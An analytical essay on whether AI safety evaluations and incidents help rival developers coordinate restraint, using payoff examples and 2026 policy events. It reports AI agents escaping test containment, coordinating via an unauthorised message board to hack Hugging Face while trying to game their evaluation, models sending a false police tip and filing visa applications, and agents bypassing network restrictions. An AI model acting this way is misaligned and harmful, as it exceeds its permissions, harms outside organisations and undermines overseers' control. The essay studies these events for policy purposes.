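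A test result can help if it reduces the expected payoff for releasing alone from 5 to 3. Before the test, both companies might underestimate how much a dangerous release would hurt them. The result could convince them that they would lose 2 points to lawsuits, attacks on their own systems or a public backlash. If they then trust each other enough to hold back, each gets 4 instead of 1.

Whether racing is in a company's own interest depends a lot on how much of the resulting harm falls on that company. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual case for racing to build AI that matches humans across the board, which is that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, because it makes several dangers more likely and also makes opponents more likely to race. This argument is fairly convincing for a catastrophe that would hit everybody,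 but less so when outsiders would bear most of the harm.

If releasing alone has a payoff of 5, somebody has to change the payoffs. A regulator could fine a company 2 points for releasing, which would make holding back the better choice whatever its rival does. Companies could also reward each other for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the company or country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If sharing were worth 2 points to each company as long as both held back, joint restraint would give each a payoff of 6, and neither would gain by releasing alone.

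Rivals can also punish each other for breaking an agreement, because they compete again with every new model. Suppose there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, and a company that breaks the agreement can expect its rival to release every time from then on. Holding back every time is then worth 8 on average, while breaking the agreement is worth 6. The threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a company expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, because it then has no later rounds to worry about.

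### What kind of result could work

An evaluation result can help developers coordinate only if they believe it. A company that has fallen behind would benefit if everyone stopped, so its competitors may suspect it of exaggerating the danger. They have less reason to doubt an outside evaluator or a test they ran themselves.

Test results also have to be comparable across models, or each company can conclude that only its competitors' models are dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may then determine the outcome. If five developers judge a dangerous model independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. If all five relied on a single test with the same error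 rate, the chance would be 10%, but when the test was wrong, all five would make the same mistake.

Finally, each company has to know that the other has seen the result. Suppose releasing alone is worth 3 and both companies have seen the result privately, but one thinks there is only a 40% chance that its rival has. It expects the rival to hold back if it has seen the result and to release otherwise. Holding back is then worth 1.6 (40% of 4) and releasing is worth 1.8 (40% of 3 plus 60% of 1), so the company releases, even though both know about the danger and would prefer to stop. A public announcement would remove this doubt, so there is reason to publish a result even if everyone concerned may already have it.

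### When information makes a race more dangerous

Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that sharing a result will do no harm, because it doesn't cover information that changes how rivals behave. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that information can make a race to build powerful AI more dangerous.

In their model, chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting corners helps. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each team picks the level of safety that is best for it given what the others do. For two teams, the paper's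 formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Low enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters less (μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting precautions would win the race or only make victory more dangerous. But when both capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. At the higher level of enmity, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions.

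When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which take risks because they expect to be behind. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. In the second row, both teams are weak often enough that public information is safer than private information.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, objected that the team with the highest score always wins in this model, whereas real research involves luck. They gave the weaker side some chance of winning and varied how much a small lead matters, which they call decisiveness (m). A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 1 and a 98% chance at m = 20. They found that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, private information becomes safer once m passes 6, the point at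 which a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. When capabilities are public, some rivals learn that they are too far apart for racing to be worthwhile, while others learn that they are nearly level. The first effect is larger when luck matters a lot.

They give a historical example of each effect. In the late 1950s, the United States thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviets publicly launched Sputnik, which led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. The researchers chose both cases to fit their model, so the cases illustrate it but don't test it.

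### News about danger and news about who is ahead

Both papers study what happens when teams learn who is ahead. In both models, the teams already know how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, so neither model includes a test that reveals an unexpected danger. Evidence of such a danger gives every team, including the leader, a reason to slow down, and the papers' findings about sharing capability information are not a reason to withhold it.

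Unfortunately, a single evaluation often reveals both a model's danger and a competitor's progress. When AISI reported that two OpenAI models could break into its hardened practice network, other developers learned that such models are dangerous and that OpenAI had built them. Suppose the danger lowers the value of releasing alone from 5 to 3, but each company also concludes from the report that being first is worth 2 points more than it had thought. The payoff is then back at 5, and no company holds back.

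Evaluators could make their results less likely to intensify the race between developers by publishing their conclusions about the risk without the scores or methods behind them. They could also announce that at least one leading model had crossed a threshold, without naming the developer. But rivals would find these vaguer results harder to check or compare with their own, so the results would be less useful for coordination.

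### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. According to OpenAI, which published its findings on 27 August, this was the first joint exercise of its kind.

OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* reports that the Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its refusals. The Claude models also often declined to answer factual questions, while the OpenAI models answered more of them but made up more facts. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary, reports that Anthropic thought o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models but had concerns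 about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All the models except o3 flattered users to some degree.

These results were unusually credible, because a competitor had produced them, and both companies published them. They were harder to compare, because each company used its own tests, and OpenAI didn't intend the results as a ranking. The results also came too late to affect the decision to release the models, which were already on sale.

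The exercise led to no obvious changes. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on flattery, invented facts and misuse, but it had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, and Anthropic hadn't tested it. The exercise does show that competitors can examine each other's models even when relations are bad. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use.

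### Pausing only with a lead

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do risks getting the 0 in the table, so it's understandable that Anthropic wanted a condition. But this condition doesn't help two close rivals stop together. If both adopted it, neither would have a significant lead, and both would carry on however alarming their test results were. The condition also makes a company's response to danger depend on information about who is ahead.

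A promise to stop if the others stop would suit the game better, at least when the payoff for releasing alone is 3. Anthropic apparently made such a promise later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, describes a June pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. It calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival will never slow down. The criticism is right if the payoff for releasing alone is 5 for even one company.

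Claude Mythos shows what can happen when only the leading developer waits. Tech Trenches cites a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claiming that the company held the model back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. AISI's tests of Mythos were public, came from a government body and also covered competing models, so they met the conditions for coordination about as well as any results have. OpenAI nevertheless launched the comparable GPT-5.5 before June, though it may have thought its safeguards were good enough.

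### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a short letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they included chief executives and chief scientists. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

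The letter's signatories said that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma. If the signatories are right about the pressure, releasing alone has a payoff of about 5, and more test results won't produce restraint unless somebody enforces it. Axios links the letter's momentum to the disclosure of what Mythos could do and to the attack on Hugging Face that month, so test results were probably part of why so many people signed.

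The US government had by then enforced some restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full rollout and split it into restricted tiers. This is the clearest case in which findings about capability led to restrictions on more than one developer, and it didn't require the two companies to trust each other. It also shows why comparable evaluation results matter, since officials restricted OpenAI based on its model's similarity to Anthropic's.

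### The pledges to let evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for slower gains in AI capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others to do so. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that this was a great idea and "we will do the same".

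Evaluators who work inside a company can do more for coordination than a published score, because they can check whether the company is keeping its promises. Rivals that trust the evaluators then don't have to guess. This matters more because, as Amodei warned, some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. He presumably meant competition law, which limits what rivals may agree to.

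Amodei gave two reasons for his case, neither of them an evaluation score: the speed at which AI was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents went beyond their assigned test.

Leaders at both companies had now said publicly that the pace was dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". So each company knew that the other saw a danger, and that the other knew the same about it. They still had no way to check on each other and no penalty for continuing at that pace.

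Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, never receive payment that depends on their findings, and disclose how much access they had. Without that disclosure, a competitor reading a report that found no problems can't tell whether the evaluators were allowed to look for them.

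### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic began to keep its pledge within about a month. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't release everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. In principle, METR can use the sensitive details to assess the danger without passing them on to competitors.

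In practice, it is hard to separate evaluation results that encourage caution from those that encourage competitors to hurry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. People who fear losing control of AI will take that finding as a warning, while a competitor may take it as a reason to speed up.

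OpenAI moved later and did less, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and under access terms agreed with the company.

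Critics doubt that this amounts to employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government, and didn't mention the September pledge.

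Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. Differences between companies in the terms they set matter more for coordination. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each could have trusted it for information about the other, but it has much wider access at Anthropic. If METR reports fewer problems at OpenAI, it will be unclear whether OpenAI is safer or METR saw less. A shared testing body might solve this. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September.

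Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and described what the company was already doing. It had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

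Neither step was clearly a response to a test result. The Straits Times quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed training "proactively", not because of a safety or security incident. The 14-day wait addresses the kind of acceleration that METR had measured a few weeks earlier, so that measurement may have influenced the decision.

The delay is also hard for rivals to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company itself decides when its security is good enough to resume. METR might be able to use its access to check the dates and tell others. The 14-day wait has also drawn criticism for being too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that runaway self-improvement takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level, in which case six 14-day waits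 would add only 12 weeks.

Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy such measures to avoid losing recruits and customers who care about safety. In the game, this would lower the payoff from releasing alone. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so also pushes its rivals to go faster.

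Amodei's proposed legislation would apply to Anthropic's rivals even if they didn't choose to copy it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists a compulsory wait of about 60 to 90 days, which authorities could extend, before a much more capable model can help build the next one. Authorities could also block a model's training or release if its safety and security didn't match its capabilities. An evaluation result would then bind every leading developer, including any that would gain by going ahead alone. Until such a law passes, competitors can use Anthropic's six-week delay to catch up.

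## AI test results and incidents as warning shots

Amodei's proposals need Congress to act, and many people expect it to do so only after something has gone wrong. They are waiting for a warning shot, an event or demonstration that reveals a serious danger before the worst harm happens. If an evaluation can serve as a warning shot, it may be worth running even when the developer has no safeguard and no rival will slow down, because the result could persuade someone with more power.

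### Scores, demonstrations and incidents

People use "warning" for three different things. A test score measures how often a model completes a task. Claude Mythos, for example, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's simulated network. In a staged demonstration, an audience watches a model do something dangerous under controlled conditions. For example, evaluators might have it break into a copy of a hospital's network in front of health officials. A real incident is unplanned and affects people who never agreed to take part.

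| | What the audience has to believe | Who gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The task resembles real harm | Nobody, if the test stays contained |
| Staged demonstration | The demonstrators didn't pick a misleadingly easy case | Nobody, if the test stays contained |
| Real incident | Something similar could happen again and do more damage | People outside the company |

A glossary by AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes a warning sign from a fire alarm. A warning sign is any event that increases concern about a risk to humanity's survival. A fire alarm creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". A test score can easily be a warning sign without being a fire alarm, because an official who reads it may become worried without knowing whether any of her colleagues are worried too.

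The blog post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people experience even a real disaster as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would signify. A comment on the post quotes the writer Gwern, who drew a similar lesson from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made threats in 2023. He thinks people infer that an event is a warning shot rather than observe it, and that others will see the same event as a minor bug.

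### From a warning to a decision

Before a warning changes anything, somebody has to notice it and believe the danger is real. A proposal also has to be ready, and someone must have the authority to adopt it.

The political scientist John Kingdon described policy change in much the same way in 1984. He thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of each other. Specialists may work on a proposal for years while politicians focus on other issues. A government is most likely to act when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. A crisis can open the window, but people still have to write the proposal and win the votes, and the window usually closes soon.

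Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, studied "focusing events", including earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Birkland found that the response depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use the event. For instance, scientists and engineers were pressing for protection against earthquakes, but fewer were doing so for hurricanes.

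Test scores make poor focusing events because they hurt nobody and come out regularly. AI incidents fit the term better, but the developer often learns of one weeks before anyone else and chooses when to announce it.

American AI policy did not begin with a crisis. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* applied Kingdon's framework to 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to focusing events. That finding predates the recent incidents, but it suggests that governments can take an interest in AI without a crisis.

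### Ngo's objection

Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worries that people build evaluations because something must be done and an evaluation is something. He wants evaluators to know what action a result should prompt. If they don't, he thinks they would often do more good by working out what that action should be, since possibly nobody else is doing so. He also expects model releases, demonstrations and warning shots to drive action much better than evaluations do by default.

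Ngo's objection is to aimless testing, and he still favours work on evaluations. He suggests that a good evaluation should measure something precisely, track progress over a wide range of ability and concern a clearly worrying capability. A test with a single pass mark is informative only around the time models begin to pass it.

He gave automating AI research as an example of a capability that worries few people, and thought that tests for it would alarm only those who already believed AI might destroy humanity. Daniel Eth disputed this in a comment on the thread. Later events also count against it, since two of the main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 address AI systems that help build their successors.

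Defenders of evaluation reply that a contained test can show people a danger without the harm of a real incident. Suppose a law would prevent 100 units of harm. A staged demonstration has a 20% chance of getting the law passed, while a real incident has a 50% chance but causes 40 units of harm. On average, the demonstration prevents 20 units of harm, while the incident prevents 50 but causes 40, a net benefit of only 10.

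The reply depends on that 20% chance, which requires an audience that doubts the danger but could be persuaded, and a drafted law for that audience to support. If legislators are already convinced, the demonstration adds nothing, and evaluators would do better not to provoke dangerous behaviour. If nobody has drafted a law, the chance may be nearer 2%, and the demonstration may not be worth doing. So Ngo is right that evaluators should decide what they want to happen, but that doesn't mean they should rely on accidents to persuade people.

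The reply also assumes that the test stays contained, and in July 2026 several did not.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI later found that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services.

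MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) describes an independent assessment by METR, in which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation scored them. The researchers focused on one week of activity and did not establish when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing.

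On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken out of test environments and gained access to outside organisations' systems on three occasions. The company had meant to run such cyber tests without internet access, but had misconfigured some of them.

### The cost of a test that escapes

These incidents were warnings about AI models, but they were also harms caused by testing. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that OpenAI chose the agents' goal and deliberately left off safeguards meant to contain them. Evaluators do this to learn what a model can do without restraint, but Hugging Face had no say in the decision.

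The test in the earlier regulatory example reduced a government's expected loss from 10 to 5. If running it also carries a 10% chance of an escape that causes a loss of 50, it adds an expected loss of 5 and is no longer worth running. A developer that bears only a fifth of the loss from an escape faces an added expected loss of just 1, so it may run the test anyway.

Only some of what people learned from the attack should count as a benefit. They learned that large numbers of agents may cooperate against instructions, which matters wherever companies use such agents. But they also learned that OpenAI's test environment leaked, and knowing this mostly helps fix a problem that OpenAI's testing created.

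Less dramatic tests can also affect outsiders. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide on 18 July. A spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached investigators. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little damage, but the people affected didn't know about it for more than eleven weeks.

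### The response from July to September

Members of Congress reacted almost at once. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited OpenAI's disclosure when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Representative Lori Trahan cited Anthropic's disclosure when she urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of advanced models. The incidents did not inspire that bill, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) traces to a draft that Trahan and a Republican colleague had released in June.

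OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the July attack. It paused work on its most capable models again in late September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It attributed the second pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around its network restrictions, rather than to the July attack.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack on 9 September, citing METR's findings. By then, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would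 give China the lead.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected new guardrails and called AI safety warnings a "hoax". In a post on 19 September, he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and blamed Democrats for the public's growing concern about AI. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

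On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Each company agreed to set internal controls, have a team check them, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent committee to review the findings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the controls should, among other things, prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. That aim fits the summer's incidents so closely that the drafters probably had them in mind, but this is an inference from the wording.

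The law firm also notes that the White House seemed to be moving towards lighter regulation as alarm grew. In June, apparently in response to the cyber risks of new models, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release. At the time, people knew about those risks largely from tests. After agents attacked real companies, he endorsed what he called "self-policing". Neither measure was binding, but the sequence counts against the expectation that incidents produce stronger action than test results.

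The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes that the New York Post, which broke the story, said the inquiry had been under way for months. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, news of the attack can't have prompted the inquiry, though the attack probably influenced what the FTC asked for. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in October the agency demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies.

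### The response from October to December

The best-documented effect of an incident on federal policy came on 9 October, when Anthropic told the government that its models had, among other things, submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. Officials never processed the applications because all were incomplete. Anthropic dealt with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had announced five days earlier to coordinate AI policy.

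On the same day, the force announced that AI companies must disclose incidents, notify those affected and repair the harm. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the force's statement, which referred to Anthropic's disclosure. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) also presents the requirement as a response to the breaches. Anthropic meanwhile restricted its models' internet access during some tests because of what it had found.

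A week later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the advice included limiting agents' access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Given their subject, the practices were probably linked to the earlier incidents.

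Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November election, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. In the poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than escaped agents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new bipartisan group of House members who plan to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response.

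CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed with the White House on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim for a board-level review by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that again describes the incidents without naming them.

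By then, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face. But the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

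### Dismissal and false alarms

Branch thinks that until the Hugging Face attack, policymakers often treated safety test findings as concerns for the future. A real attack removes doubt that a model could do such a thing outside a laboratory. But because OpenAI had told its agents to look for weaknesses and had switched off safeguards, a sceptic can still excuse inaction by describing the attack as an accident at one careless company.

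Some warnings also deserve to be dismissed. Suppose officials receive ten alarming reports, only one of which is about a real danger. Responding to a report costs 1 unit, and responding to the real one prevents 20 units of harm. Officials should respond to all ten, because they would spend 10 units to prevent 20 units of harm. But if they stop listening after five false alarms, and the real danger is equally likely to be in any of the ten reports, they have a 50% chance of missing it.

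Officials can reduce this problem by separating present dangers from future ones, as Leicht proposed for test results. In December, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed discoveries about the encryption that protects data, the National Security Agency urged immediate work on better standards. The White House said the discoveries did not "present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, since replacing encryption takes a long time. The agency's advice would not be a false alarm just because no attack came the next month.

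### Repeated alarms

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed many incidents by the end of October, but there is little sign that people had begun to ignore them. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The October reporting requirement also followed incidents that Anthropic considered less severe than its earlier ones.

The number of disclosures is a poor guide to how badly models are behaving. Anthropic began reviewing old records in July and found most of its October cases that way, so some of the apparent increase came from searching harder. If companies later search less, the number will fall and people may wrongly conclude that the models have improved.

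### Action that is quick but weak

A politician who wants to respond while the public is paying attention has to use whatever proposal is available. The AI Kill Switch Act took two days. Its definition of a reportable incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to expose a system's weaknesses). It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, while the Hugging Face attack in July involved an unreleased model. The bill's sponsors cited that attack, but the bill as written probably wouldn't require a company to report one like it.

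The federal reporting requirement seems to cover such incidents, but PJ Media notes that the force named no penalty for failing to report them. The accord is not legally binding either. An October draft law from Anthropic would have let the government ask a court to block a model, but only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Critics said this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds. The SAFE AI Act is stronger, but most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, and developers might have replaced their leading models several times by then.

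Weak action can do harm if it closes the policy window. Legislators may think they have dealt with the problem, and companies can cite the accord against a proposed law. But early measures can also prepare for stronger ones, since an auditor hired under the accord could later do the same work under a statute. It is too early to tell which effect the accord will have.

A crisis can also prompt strong but misguided action. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* warns that an AI catastrophe might make extreme policies possible that don't directly address what went wrong, and that the people who gain power might carry them out badly. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives this uncertainty as a reason to work out good responses in advance. Evaluators could help by testing, before legislators need the answer, whether a proposed safeguard would have stopped an earlier incident.

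### What would have happened without the incidents

Crediting the incidents with the political response requires some idea of what would have happened without them. AISI had published its Mythos results in April, and employees were organising the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* attributed growing concern partly to viral warnings from two researchers that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade. The post *Warning shots* argues that both minor incidents and deliberate campaigns can change opinion by drawing attention to AI. If so, the campaigns might have produced some of the response by themselves.

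Comparing successive drafts of a bill could help separate these causes. If the June draft of the FRONTIER Act had weak rules on incident reporting and later versions had stronger ones, the incidents would be a plausible explanation for the change. Trahan's revised version does expand incident reporting. It also adds rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and the break-ins are a much weaker explanation for that addition. Records of why her staff made each change would be better evidence than the dates of the changes.

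A single poll result of 64% can't show whether public opinion changed. Researchers would also need results for the same question from before July.

The government announced no reporting requirement in July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on a private company. Lau and colleagues report that in September OpenAI also disclosed that its models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US government websites. The government announced a requirement only on 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure. The Super Intelligence Force had been created five days earlier, so the government may have acted then because it finally had a body able to act, which explains the timing at least as well as the incidents do.

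A fair comparison would also separate the July attack from the investigation that followed. Without METR and Redwood's researchers, Hawley would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what its agents did. The researchers gave him the number of agents involved, evidence that they had cooperated and a likely motive. Ngo may be right that incidents usually do more than evaluations to make politicians act, but politicians may still need evaluators to tell them what happened.
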